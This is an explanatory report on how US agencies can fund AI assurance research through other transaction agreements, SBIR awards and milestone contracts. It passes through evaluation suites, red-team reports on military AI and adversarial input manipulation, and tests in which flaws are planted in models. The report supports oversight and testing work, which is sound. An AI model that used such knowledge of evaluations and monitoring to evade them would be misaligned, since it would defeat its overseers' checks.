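# Other transaction agreements, SBIR awards and milestone contracts for buying AI assurance research

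## AI assurance research and the ways the US government can pay for it

Other transaction agreements, Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) awards and contracts that pay on completed milestones give US federal agencies more freedom than standard procurement contracts when buying research or new technology. Agencies have used them for rockets, vaccines and software. They can also use them for AI assurance research, which produces evidence or tools for judging whether an AI system is safe, reliable and secure. This research includes evaluations, robustness tests, monitoring and red teaming (attacks that testers stage to find weaknesses). Most experience with these funding methods comes from other technologies and applies only partly to AI.

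The Department of Defense (DOD, also called the Department of War since September 2025) uses "assurance" in a fairly exact sense. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines it as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that a system, working within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks for as long as it is in service. Those grounds are presented in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a claim about the system is true. The evidence is hard to get from ordinary software testing because testers cannot try every condition, a tiny change in the input can produce a very different output, and the system may change after deployment as it learns or as its surroundings shift. The paper gives the example of a hypothetical robot whose software passes a conventional penetration test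 and whose mechanical parts satisfy a safety board. Doctored sensor data could still steer the robot into a dangerous maneuver, because neither the testers nor the board checked for that.

### What the research delivers

An evaluation suite is a set of test questions or tasks with a method for scoring the answers. The company Scale AI built a recent example, DualChem, with CAISSI, the federal government's AI testing center. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it has 600 dual-use chemistry questions, meaning that the answers could serve good or harmful ends, and it measures how much help a model would give a novice. Scale tested about 30 leading models. The typical model answered about half the questions correctly, the best answered about 67% correctly, and models that recognized a question as dual-use mostly answered it anyway. Scale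 keeps the questions private because models learn any test that spreads widely. A private suite like this is suited to an agency that will run it itself on each new model. A public suite would help more people but would probably stop being useful sooner.

A red-team report records which attacks worked on a particular system and what the defenders could do about them. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), DOD's agency for high-risk research, describes in *SABER* a program to build a model AI red team for the military. DARPA wants the team to attack autonomous ground and air vehicles that could enter service within one to three years. By 2014, researchers had shown that they could manipulate an AI system by controlling its input. But as DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) points out, most such demonstrations took place in laboratories, where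 the attackers had full access to the data and the system's inner workings. It is largely unknown how well the attacks would work in the field. A report on one vehicle is mainly useful to whoever operates that vehicle, and publishing it would help an enemy. The attack techniques are more widely useful because other testers can reuse them.

Monitoring tools are programs that check a deployed system for failures, misuse or a gradual loss of accuracy. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), DOD's central AI office, wants project teams to ask themselves about continuous monitoring. An agency runs such a tool on its own systems, so buying one is much like buying any other software, although people outside the agency can also benefit if the license lets them use it.

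Unlike the other purchases, a research finding mainly benefits everyone rather than a particular buyer. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (AIQ), a 2024 call for proposals, sought mathematical results on when a model's test performance carries over to untested situations. In the simplest case, a method has to predict a model's result on unseen problems to within 5% of the measured value. DARPA's *AIQ* page notes that current evaluations resemble quizzes for people, and that there is no reason to expect a model to give the same answers after even a simple rewording of the questions. Once researchers publish a result like this, DOD and every company, university and foreign government can use it. DARPA strongly encouraged proposers to release their software under permissive open-source licenses.

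### The line between procurement and assistance

The law also distinguishes awards by who benefits. Congress established the distinction in the late 1970s, and the current rules are in the United States Code's *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2021). An agency must use a procurement contract when its principal purpose is to acquire property or services "for the direct benefit or use of the ..." It must use a grant or a cooperative agreement when its principal purpose is to give assistance, which means transferring money or something else of value to support a public purpose that Congress has authorized.

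Whether an award is procurement or assistance depends on its purpose, not on the subject of the research or the type of organization doing it. A university can therefore hold a procurement contract, and a company can hold a grant. Suppose a laboratory studies how easily users can get a chatbot to break its safety rules. The study is procurement if DOD orders it to decide whether to deploy that chatbot, but assistance if a science agency funds it so that the whole field can learn from it.

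Agencies may use a procurement contract whenever they decide that one is appropriate in a specific instance, but the same chapter gives them no matching freedom to use a grant for something they mainly want to buy for themselves. In the AIQ call, DARPA said that winners might receive a procurement contract, a cooperative agreement or an other transaction agreement.

### Five instruments, one program and one payment term

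The standard procurement contract follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's common rules on competition, pricing, accounting and other matters. An agency can specify a deliverable and require the contractor to provide it, which suits a red-team report on a named system. But a firm new to federal work has many rules to learn first.

Under a grant, the agency pays for work that supports a public purpose and does not expect to be substantially involved in carrying it out. Grants suit open-ended research questions, but they give the agency little power to require a particular tool if it later decides it wants one.

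A cooperative agreement is also assistance, but the agency expects to be substantially involved. For instance, government scientists might help design the experiments or run some of the tests.

A prize competition pays entrants for results that judges assess under published rules. An agency can hold one to get a tool it needs or to draw researchers to a neglected problem, so prizes don't fit neatly under either procurement or assistance, and Congress has given agencies separate authority to run them. Whatever the purpose, most entrants pay for their own failed attempts.

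An other transaction agreement (OTA) is a legally binding agreement, outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), whose terms the agency and the performer negotiate. Only agencies with specific permission from Congress can sign one. An OTA is not legally a procurement contract, grant or cooperative agreement, but it can serve a similar purpose to any of them. DOD's prototype agreements are the closest to ordinary procurement.

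SBIR is a program, not a type of agreement. It reserves part of large agencies' research budgets for small firms, and agencies can award the money through more than one instrument. DOD mostly uses contracts, while the National Institutes of Health mostly uses grants. A milestone payment is a term in an agreement under which the government pays a fixed amount when an event or result defined in advance occurs. Negotiators can include this term in a FAR contract, a cooperative agreement or an OTA. One award can therefore combine SBIR funding, a FAR contract and milestone payments.

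### The buyers and what they need

Two of the four main buyers have new names. In September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence," and on November 13 CDAO, still the more familiar name, became the Super Intelligence Office (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, notes that the new wording does not change existing AI regulations, and the office has promised that its open solicitations will continue.

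CDAO needs evidence about systems that DOD already uses or is about to use. Its testing group aims to give commanders, program managers and others "justified confidence" that those systems meet their requirements, according to CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024). CDAO also maintains a self-assessment toolkit for project teams. Congress has since added to this work through the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which requires a DOD-wide framework for assessing AI models, with performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The head of CDAO leads the team responsible, which must assess DOD's major AI systems by 2028, as summarized in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence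 model assessment and oversight")* (2025). That deadline probably favors evaluation suites and red-team reports over theorems. However, Vincent found that the office's redesigned website names only its two top officials, so outsiders hoping to sell either product will have some trouble finding the right person.

DARPA buys research before anyone knows whether it will work. It does not field the systems that its research is meant to improve, so another organization has to adopt the results. The AIQ reviewers therefore had to consider whether a proposer's intellectual property terms would hinder that transfer.

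The Defense Innovation Unit's (DIU) job is to bring commercial technology into the military, and it relies heavily on prototype OTAs to do so. It needs assurance work to provide evidence that a product built for civilian customers will keep working under military conditions and against a hostile opponent. This testing is likely to be one part of a larger prototype project, so a research group that sells only assurance may have to join another organization's bid. DIU, DARPA and CDAO all come under DOD's chief technology officer, according to a January 2026 DOD release that Military Online (2026) reposted.

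The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the civilian member of the group, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute and then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before taking its current name. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its remit includes unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems and helps industry write voluntary standards. This work requires good test sets and sound measurement methods.

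The US center for AI safety, CAISSI, has little money to buy assurance research. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The center has no permanent director, and former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. The center has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, but it still produces guidance on methods. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on a CAISSI draft about measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise could not.

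CAISI's best-known agreements give it access to developers' models rather than pay for research. In May 2026, when it had completed more than 40 evaluations, it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes as collaborations. The companies voluntarily let government evaluators examine models before release, often with the safeguards weakened or removed. The developer supplies the model and CAISI does the testing, so there is no outside researcher to pay.

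Scale and CAISSI made DualChem in a similar way, under a cooperative research and development agreement, which lets a federal laboratory contribute staff and equipment but not give its partner money. One of the clearest examples of a government evaluation suite was therefore made without any of the five instruments. Scale has an AI testing business and can afford to work without payment from the laboratory. A five-person nonprofit usually cannot, so someone has to pay for its work if the government wants it.

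### Three tests for comparing the routes

Speed is the time from an agency's call for proposals to a signed agreement, first payment and usable result. It matters more for AI than for most technologies because the systems being tested keep changing. In its June 2024 call, DARPA listed Llama and phi-2 among the models for AIQ's evaluations. The program's two 18-month phases were planned to start in January 2025 and would end in January 2028, when both models will be long out of date. A delay that long would make a red-team report on a particular model obsolete, though a theorem might still be useful.

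Control over deliverables covers what the agency can require, what it may do with the results and who else can see them. More control is not always better. DualChem needs secrecy because it would lose its value if the questions leaked, but the AIQ results would be much less useful if DOD withheld them.

Burden on small entrants is the time and money a small company, university group or nonprofit needs to find an opportunity, apply for it, follow the rules and stay solvent until payment arrives. In the AIQ competition, applicants first sent a two-page abstract, and only those whom DARPA encouraged could submit a full proposal, with separate technical and cost volumes. DARPA also told applicants to budget for seven three-day trips and to plan on hosting a meeting of 40 people. A large contractor has staff for this work, but in a small research group the researchers may well have to do it themselves.

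## How an other transaction agreement works

Negotiators of a DOD OTA write its terms from scratch, within limits that Congress set in title 10 of the US Code. Section 4021 covers research OTAs, and section 4022 covers prototype OTAs and any production that follows. In 1989, Congress gave DARPA temporary permission to use OTAs for research, according to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. Congress later made the permission permanent, extended it to all of DOD, and added prototypes and production.

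### From open call to follow-on award

An Army purchase of helicopter equipment is a useful example because a losing bidder sued, which put the details on record. The Army wanted to upgrade its Aviation Ground Power Units, which crews use to service helicopters. According to PubKGroup, a publisher of government contracting news, the Army issued a request for white papers through an intermediary that manages OTAs. A white paper briefly describes what the bidder would build and how, and takes far less work than a full proposal. Five firms sent white papers and the Army picked two. The Army requested one prototype unit, with an option for ten more, and told bidders that a production award might follow. That award could have covered 150 units, according to Solosky and McCarty's *Seeking Connection (to a Procurement or Proposed Procurement)* (2025).

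Some offices ask bidders for oral presentations before they choose one. The Space Force did this when it bought command-and-control software for missile-warning satellites, instead of following the more standardized steps of a FAR competition. This probably helps a small AI lab, because its researchers can answer technical questions on the spot and it doesn't need to hire proposal writers.

Negotiation comes next, and here an OTA differs most from a standard contract. Officials running a competition under the FAR generally restrict direct conversation with bidders while the call is open, but under an OTA they can show a bidder draft language and revise it together. The two sides settle the work, the price, the milestones that trigger payment, the data rights and how either side may end the agreement. A lab that wants to publish its methods has to raise this during negotiation. The government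 can still ask for FAR-like terms, and a small lab without a lawyer may find negotiating terms from scratch harder than dealing with a standard form.

An agreements officer, a DOD official with special training and authority to award OTAs, then signs. Expensive projects need higher-level approval. The U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* (section 4022) requires a written finding that an OTA is essential to the project's success if DOD expects the prototype to cost more than $100 million. Above $500 million, a more senior official must find that the OTA is essential to critical national security objectives, and DOD must notify the defense committees in Congress at least 30 days ahead. AI assurance purchases are unlikely to come near either threshold, since CAISSI's whole annual budget is a tenth of the lower one.

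The performer then builds the prototype, and DOD tests it and decides whether the project succeeded. If it did, and if DOD chose the performer through competitive procedures, DOD can award the production work to the same performer without a new competition. The production award can be another OTA or a FAR contract. Since December 2022, DOD has been able to skip the new competition even if the original request did not mention production. Within a consortium, a successful project can lead to a production award even if the other projects fail.

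Since 2024, the legal definition of "production" has included work to "sustain, or otherwise implement" a prototype's results for continued or expanded use. Suppose CDAO holds a competition for a test suite, picks one firm and tries the suite on a single chatbot. If the trial succeeds, CDAO could pay the same firm to run the tests on every model that DOD adopts, with no new competition. The first competition may therefore be worth much more than the initial award, and a lab that skips it because that award is small may never get another chance to bid.

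CDAO would first have to decide what counts as success for a test suite. It would be better to judge the suite by whether it finds flaws the testers already know about, or correctly predicts failures in later use, than by whether the chatbot passes or fails it. The parties can write such a criterion into the agreement, and should do so before anyone has seen the results.

### Who can take part

DOD may sign a prototype OTA only if the project meets at least one of these conditions:

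- At least one nontraditional defense contractor or nonprofit research institution participates "to a significant extent."
- Every significant participant outside the government is a small business or a nontraditional defense contractor.
- Sources other than the federal government pay at least a third of the project's cost.
- The agency's senior procurement executive finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement, because it allows business arrangements, or an expansion of the defense supply base, that a contract would not.

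An AI safety nonprofit that does research, or a young company with no defense business, can satisfy the requirement by doing a significant part of the work. Neither has to contribute money, which matters because few assurance groups could pay a third of the cost.

The participation condition is easy to meet, however. Under DOD's guidance, supplying one important new technology can count as "significant" participation, so a large defense contractor can qualify by bringing in a specialist partner. This gives a lab with a good evaluation method some bargaining power. Some very large companies also count as nontraditional defense contractors, including Microsoft, according to GAO. About 94% of the money DOD committed through OTAs from fiscal 2021 to 2024 went to agreements that reported significant nontraditional participation, but GAO found that DOD does not know how much of it reached the nontraditional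 firms.

### Whether an evaluation can count as a prototype

In December 2022, Congress defined "prototype project" to cover more than building an object or a piece of software. A prototype project may address a proof of concept, a model, a process (including a business process), a pilot of commercial technology for defense purposes, or the demonstration of operational utility, among other things. It must be directly relevant to making DOD personnel more effective or to improving systems that DOD uses, is developing or proposes to acquire.

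A monitoring tool for a DOD system fits easily under an other transaction agreement, because someone has to build and test the software. An evaluation method also seems to fit, because it is a process, and applying it to one real system is a proof of concept.

A red-team report is harder to treat as a prototype. An agency that wants to know whether a particular drone is easy to fool is buying a service that ends when the report arrives. The agency could describe the attack procedure as the prototype and the report as its demonstration, which is reasonable if DOD means to reuse the procedure on other drones. If the agency only wants the report, a FAR contract is the more natural choice, and a competitor could object that the agency is using an OTA to get around the procurement rules.

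General research is the worst fit for a prototype OTA, because a mathematical result of the kind DARPA sought in AIQ has no direct connection to any one DOD system. A research OTA suits it better, because section 4021 covers basic, applied and advanced research. DOD's guide presents research OTAs as a way to support work that benefits both commercial companies and the government. The statute also shields some information from public-records requests for five years, which may reassure a company that has to reveal how its model works.

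A research OTA has two disadvantages compared with a prototype OTA. First, DOD is supposed to contribute no more than the other parties do, where practicable. Congress exempted prototypes from this rule. A nonprofit with no other funder may find it hard to match DOD's contribution, although "where practicable" allows DOD to pay more in some cases. Second, a research OTA does not allow DOD to move to production without a new competition. A lab that expects its theory to become a tool for DOD would need a separate prototype agreement to avoid that competition.

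### Rules that fall away and laws that remain

Under an OTA, an agency can skip the FAR's formal requests for proposals and its prescribed methods for choosing a winner. The performer does not have to follow federal cost accounting standards and generally does not have to certify its cost and pricing data. For a small lab, these accounting exemptions are probably the greatest benefit. Firms that sell mainly to commercial customers often lack accounting systems that meet the government's standards. Two Army programs that GAO examined ran into this problem when they moved from OTAs to FAR contracts. In one of them, the main contractor ended up buying the smaller firm.

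The government gives up some protection in return. Without cost data, officials have more trouble telling whether a price is fair. One official who had handled a production OTA told GAO that the government would have struck a better deal under the FAR. Under the FAR, the government can end a contract whenever it likes but the contractor generally can't, whereas some OTAs let either side withdraw. Such a clause is risky for an office that can't deploy a system until an outside lab finishes testing it, because the lab could leave halfway through.

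Several legal duties still apply to OTAs. DOD must use competitive procedures "to the maximum extent practicable." Congress also applied the procurement ethics rules to prototype OTAs, including the ban on leaking bids and information about how officials are choosing among them. Laws on fraud, classified information and export control apply whatever the type of agreement.

A prototype OTA that pays more than $5 million must normally let GAO examine the participants' records for up to three years after the final payment. A participant is exempt if it signed no other agreement in the previous year that gives government auditors access, so a lab new to federal work would usually be exempt. An agency can also waive the requirement by notifying Congress and GAO.

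The agreements officer's experience matters a good deal because so much depends on negotiation. Defense Acquisition University, which trains DOD's buyers, advises that OTAs need experienced officers who are comfortable using their judgment. One DOD component told GAO that it had turned down requests for production OTAs because it lacked experienced staff. An officer who must also judge whether a benchmark measures anything useful will need technical help, probably from CDAO or an outside adviser.

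### Civilian agencies

Outside DOD, the terms of OTA authority vary by agency. The Department of Energy has had OTA authority since 2005, on terms that largely follow DOD's research statute. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) can also sign OTAs. Its mission limits it to health, so it could support tests of a diagnostic model but not a general study of chatbot safety. The National Science Foundation's founding law gives it considerable freedom by allowing it to use contracts "or other arrangements" for research.

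NIST matters most here because CAISSI is part of it. NIST's clearest OTA authority comes from the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act, which covers the Commerce Department's semiconductor programs. CAISSI would need a legal opinion before it could safely assume that this authority extends to AI testing. Its small budget limits it more than its choice of instrument does.

Homeland Security's authority to use other transaction agreements is temporary. A 2022 law set it to expire on September 30, 2024, according to the statutory notes on the trade-law site CustomsMobile, so a lab hoping to sell to the department would want to check for a later renewal before writing a white paper. Earlier versions of the law made the department's prototype projects follow the conditions Congress had set for the Defense Department's.

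### Growing use and uncertain results

Congress and both Trump administrations have pushed DOD toward OTAs. In 2017 Congress told the Secretary of Defense to prefer them in science, technology and prototyping programs. In March 2025 the Secretary made them the default for programs on the software acquisition pathway, DOD's process for delivering software in frequent releases. An executive order in April 2025 directed DOD to prefer them in its acquisitions generally. An AI testing tool is software, so a program on the software pathway would now normally buy one through an OTA.

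The statute has barely changed since then. The proposed FoRGED Act would have let DOD award production OTAs for new or proven technology without first completing a prototype, but Section 4022 still has no such provision. PolicyRisk's *Authority of the Department of Defense to Carry Out Certain Prototype Projects*, a copy of the section updated in September 2026, lists only one amendment after 2024, which corrected the spelling of an official's title.

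GAO's September 2025 audit is the best evidence on how DOD has used the authority. GAO analyzed federal contract records for fiscal years 2021 through 2024, compared them with DOD's reports to Congress, and examined 18 major weapon systems in more detail. DOD's commitments through prototype and production OTAs rose from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to over $18 billion in fiscal 2024. From fiscal 2021 through 2024, prototype OTAs accounted for $56.3 billion of the $62.9 billion total, or 90%. The audit did not cover research OTAs, so these figures exclude the agreements best suited to general assurance research.

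Nobody knows how many of the prototypes led to production. DOD keeps track of production OTAs, which came to about $2 billion in fiscal 2024, but it has no reliable way to track prototypes that moved into production under a FAR contract. Its staff list those contracts by hand, and for fiscal 2023 they reported 48. GAO found that only seven were FAR production contracts and that most of the rest were OTAs. DOD officials said they had accidentally left a field out of the form, and DOD agreed to set up a tracking system.

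Of the 18 weapon systems in GAO's sample, 10 had moved, or planned to move, to FAR contracts for further development before production. Two planned to go into production without a new competition, which is one of the main attractions of a prototype OTA. Two others planned to deliver everything through successive prototype OTAs. The Army had canceled one of the remaining four, and plans for the other three were still open. GAO chose large, costly systems and warned that they do not represent OTAs in general. Officials told GAO that going into production without a new competition works better for small projects such as software applications, because complex hardware often needs more development and new supply chains after the prototype. An evaluation suite is software, so in this respect it is a much better candidate than complex hardware.

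### The Army's headset

The Army's agreement with Microsoft went wrong on a much larger scale. Microsoft adapted its commercial augmented-reality headset into the Integrated Visual Augmentation System, a set of sensors, a display and a body-worn computer meant to help soldiers understand their surroundings and find targets. The Army signed a 10-year production OTA worth up to $21.9 billion. Hardware and software problems delayed the program, and the Army reduced its scale and value. By April 2025 the Army had committed about $1.4 billion and was planning a new competition to design and prototype another version.

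The OTA probably did not cause the technical problems. Headsets for soldiers are difficult to make, and DOD has also had plenty of trouble with FAR contracts. Officials told GAO that a well-written OTA cannot make up for a badly planned purchase. For example, the Army canceled its howitzer program after finding that the gun could not withstand repeated firing, and GAO attributed the failure to immature technology rather than the type of agreement.

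An OTA can let an agency move from a prototype to a very large commitment without holding another competition. DOD itself decides whether the prototype succeeded, and officials who spent years on a project may be inclined to think it did. The government's software system for background checks followed a similar course. DOD signed a prototype OTA in 2018, expected full deployment in 2019, ran into several delays, and signed a production OTA in 2021 anyway.

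AI assurance projects involve far less money, but an agency could more easily miss a failure. Soldiers notice when a headset doesn't work. When a test suite finds no dangerous behavior, the buyer can't tell from that result whether the model is safe or the suite is bad. Before signing a follow-on award, an agency could ask a separate team to plant known flaws in a model and see how many the suite finds. This would take some time, but relying on a bad test for years would be much worse.

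### How much competition is enough

DOD can also skip competition at the start. Davis and Faturechi (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Gave $350 Million in Contracts to a Firm Closely Tied* that DOD signed a $281 million no-bid deal in June 2026 for Alvarez & Marsal Federal to advise the office of George Kollitides, a senior DOD official. The consulting firm had already received a $67 million deal shortly after Kollitides arrived at DOD. He had long been a partner at an affiliated company, Alvarez & Marsal Capital, and a securities filing in April, months after he started at DOD, still listed him as a senior adviser there. He left that company after the reporters began asking about his financial ties.

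Both deals were OTAs. Experts told the reporters that using a no-bid OTA for consulting was extraordinary. But an agency might defend one by pointing to the broad definition of a prototype, which can include a "business process." That definition also helps a lab that wants to sell an evaluation method. At $281 million, a prototype OTA needs a written finding that the agreement is essential, but DOD does not have to notify Congress beforehand.

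A no-bid award would be especially damaging in AI assurance, because people have to trust the result. If an agency picks a testing firm without competition, and the firm has ties to the agency or the company whose model it tests, outsiders will have good reason to doubt a favorable report even if the work was sound.

It doesn't follow that every purchase should be open to as many bidders as possible. Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker (2026), in *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies*, studied a rule that required DOD offices to advertise contracts on a central website if they expected the value to exceed $25,000. They looked at contracts between $10,000 and $40,000 and compared those on either side of the line. Contracts just above and just below it should be much alike apart from the advertising, so differences in their outcomes are probably due to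 it. (Officials can adjust a contract's value to avoid the rule, and the researchers used the bunching of contracts around the line to estimate the effect on prices.)

Advertising raised the number of bids by about 60% and lowered prices by 6%, but it also made cost overruns 7% more likely and delays 8% more likely. These problems arose mainly in purchases of services and in complex purchases, where a contract cannot specify everything the buyer wants. The researchers found that the main reason was that advertising drew in firms that bid low and then performed poorly. The winners were also 14% less likely to be small businesses.

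Carril and colleagues then built a model of how buyers and bidders behave and used it to test other rules. The cheapest policy was to advertise nearly every purchase of simple, fully specified products and few of the complex ones. It would cut DOD's costs by 1.5%, or $104 million a year. When officials decided for themselves, they could avoid unsuitable bidders, but they also tended to favor suppliers they already knew.

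AI assurance looks like the complex kind of purchase. An agency can require 600 test questions, but it can't easily specify their quality, so a low bidder could meet the letter of the agreement with a useless test. This is a reasonable argument for inviting a modest number of qualified labs rather than advertising to everyone.

Still, the study covered small contracts that DOD awarded to the lowest bidder. An agency choosing among white papers can reject a cheap but weak idea, so wide advertising should do less harm under an OTA than it did in the study. The study also doesn't support awards made without competition, let alone to a firm with ties to the official it will advise, since its contracts drew 3.5 bids on average. The Army's ground power purchase, with five white papers and two winners, is closer to what the evidence supports.

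### Challenging an award

A firm that loses a FAR competition can usually protest to GAO, but a firm that loses an OTA competition usually cannot. GAO will consider only a complaint, made before the award, that an agency is wrongly using an OTA to buy goods or services. It won't examine how the agency judged the proposals. In 2019 it declined to hear a protest from MD Helicopters, a small business that the Army had not selected to build a prototype of a new reconnaissance aircraft. The company then sued in a federal district court in Arizona, which also declined to hear the case and held that such disputes belong in the US Court of Federal Claims.

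That court can hear a protest only if it arises "in connection with a procurement or a proposed procurement," and its judges disagree about when an OTA qualifies. In 2022, the court held that the OTA in the ground power case qualified because it could lead to an order for 150 units. The order was not certain, but the losing firm, Hydraulics International, had no chance at it after losing the prototype competition.

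In February 2025 another judge went further and declared the U.S. Court of Federal Claims "the de facto forum" for OTA protests. Raytheon had protested the selection of Northrop Grumman for a missile defense system under an OTA worth $650 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Raytheon Can Challenge Northrop's 'Other Transaction' Selection* (2025). The government argued that no procurement was involved, but the judge disagreed. The ruling's working definition covers agreements meant to give the government a direct benefit in the form of products or services, and it borrows from the law that separates procurement from assistance.

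Four months later Judge Hertling took a narrower view in Hertling (2025), where a company called Telesto challenged how the Army had run the prototype phase of a project to combine its business software systems. Hertling held that a firm may contest the decision to use an OTA if the agency's main purpose is eventually to buy something. The firm may protest again once the prototype has succeeded and the agency has decided to make a follow-on award. Between those points no court can hear a complaint, which Hertling called a "jurisdictional blackout." Arnold & Porter's *Court of Federal Claims Specifies “Jurisdictional Blackout” During OT Prototype Phase* (2025) explains that Hertling also applied a rule that bidders must object to flaws in a call for proposals before bidding closes.

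The limits of the court's jurisdiction over OTA protests are still changing. In July 2026 two makers of uncrewed boats, Saildrone and Blue Water Autonomy, sued in the same court, alleging that the Navy had unfairly excluded them from a program to buy medium-sized vessels, according to Ceder's *2 defense tech companies sue US Navy after losing out on MUSV* (2026). Another judge has since accepted jurisdiction over some OTA protests, apparently in that case. Morrison Foerster's *Blue Water, Murky Seas* (2026) describes the ruling as the court's broadest claim yet to jurisdiction over them.

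A lab that loses a competition to build an evaluation suite for DOD would have its best chance in court if the agency had planned follow-on work from the start. Its case would be much weaker over a research OTA for a general study, since the government would not be buying a product or service mainly for itself. But a lawsuit could easily cost more than a small prototype agreement is worth, so it is more practical for most small bidders to read the call closely and raise any objection before the deadline.

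## How the Small Business Innovation Research program works

A small company can avoid much of this negotiation by applying to the SBIR program, where it competes only against other small companies. Congress created the program in 1982. Any agency that spends $100 million or more a year on research outside its own laboratories must reserve 3.2% of that money for SBIR awards. Eleven agencies do so, including DOD, NASA and the Commerce Department, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). They committed $4.4 billion in fiscal 2022, the latest year in the official statistics.

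Congress has already reserved the money, so an official who wants AI assurance research doesn't need a new budget for it. But the official has to get a suitable topic into the agency's next call, or find a firm willing to propose the work under a general one. The program could help CAISI, whose own budget is tiny, because the Commerce Department's reserve depends on the whole department's research spending.

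A smaller related program, Small Business Technology Transfer (STTR), pays small companies to work with universities and other research institutions. Six agencies have STTR programs. An AI safety group at a university could take part through STTR, but a company would have to hold the award.

### From feasibility study to sale

Phase I pays a firm to find out whether an idea is feasible. A firm with a new way of finding hidden flaws in language models might try it on one model and report how many planted flaws it caught. Phase II pays for development and a demonstration. The firm might build a working tool and try it on several DOD systems. Phase III is the work that follows, such as a government purchase or commercial sales, and SBIR money can't pay for it.

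Award sizes vary so much that published figures often seem to conflict. OpenGrants, a company that helps applicants find funding, attributes the confusion to several overlapping limits. The Small Business Administration (SBA), which oversees the program, has a basic guideline of $150,000 for Phase I. Agencies may exceed it by up to half without a waiver, and inflation adjustments and agencies' own ceilings also affect the limit. In April 2026 NASA raised its maximum by 50%, to $225,000 for Phase I and $1,275,000 for Phase II, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA shifts SBIR/STTR to BAA model with higher funding caps* (2026). The Agriculture Department's current ceiling for Phase II is only $650,000. A typical Phase I award would probably pay one or two AI researchers for several months, with little left for computing.

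A firm that has already shown its idea is feasible can sometimes skip Phase I and apply for a direct-to-Phase-II award. According to Granted AI, which sells grant-writing software, seven of the 13 Air Force topics in DOD's October 2026 release offered these awards, at $2 million each. This route suits an assurance lab that has published a benchmark and wants to turn it into a tool. It is less useful to researchers with an idea but no results, who must pay for the feasibility work themselves or find a Phase I topic.

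The most valuable part of an SBIR award may be that it lets an agency give the firm a Phase III contract, for work that builds on the earlier award, without holding a new competition. This doesn't guarantee the firm a sale, but it lets an interested agency buy quickly. A prototype OTA can lead to production in a similar way, but only after DOD has decided that the prototype succeeded, whereas a Phase III contract can follow directly from a Phase I study. A lab that wins $150,000 to try out a monitoring method could therefore later sell DOD the finished tool for far more without competing against other bidders.

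In the Navy's program, about 40% of the Phase I winners in a competition go on to Phase II, and at most one of them receives a Phase III contract.

### What Congress changed in 2026

The Small Business Innovation and Economic Security Act (P.L. 119-83), which became law on April 13, ended a lapse of about six months in the SBIR and STTR programs and extended both to September 30, 2031. Its largest addition is the Strategic Breakthrough Award, worth up to $30 million. Many SBIR firms build a working prototype in Phase II and then run out of money before anyone buys it, and Congress meant the new awards to fund them through that period. Crowell & Moring's *SBIR/STTR Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026) notes that the Air Force already had similar schemes.

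Only agencies whose required SBIR spending exceeds $100 million a year can make these awards. They may use up to 0.5% of their outside research budgets, which is about a sixth of their SBIR money. The text of the act in the Congressional Record (2026) sets these conditions for every agency:

- The firm has won at least one Phase II award before.
- It matches the award dollar for dollar with new private capital, new government money from outside Phases I and II, or both.
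- Market research shows that its technology is an effective solution.
- The project lasts no more than 48 months.

The agency can pay the whole amount as one award or as a series of awards that depend on reaching development or production milestones. It must complete the award within 90 days of receiving the proposal.

DOD's conditions are stricter. The technology must be ready enough to use and must meet a high-priority military need. A senior acquisition official must also commit to including it in a program objective memorandum, the document in which DOD plans its spending several years ahead. At least 20% of the matching money must be new DOD funding. For a full $30 million award, a firm would need $30 million in matching money, at least $6 million of it from DOD. Money it raised in an earlier investment round wouldn't count, because the act requires the match to come "as a result of"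 the award.

Very few AI assurance firms could meet these conditions soon. A company that sells monitoring software to both banks and DOD might. A firm whose only product is a secret test set would struggle to attract private capital, but it could in principle match the award entirely with government money if another office were willing to pay. The factors the act says an agency should consider also include whether a technology area is "undercapitalized by private investment," which describes much of AI assurance well. This could help a firm's case, but the firm would still need matching funds.

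Other changes are smaller but could matter to more firms. The act lets the Department of Energy and NASA make direct-to-Phase-II awards, which previously only DOD, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Education could make. It also extends the option to STTR. Contracting staff must be trained on Phase III, since some may not know that they can buy without a new competition, and agencies must write model contracts for all three phases. The government's contract database will have to record which contracts are Phase III awards and whether other contracts use SBIR-funded technology. If agencies fill in those fields accurately, it should be easier to see which SBIR projects led to a purchase. DOD still can't reliably track this for its prototype OTAs. The act also tightens screening for foreign ties and requires agencies to cap the number of proposals from each firm.

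### Open and conventional topics

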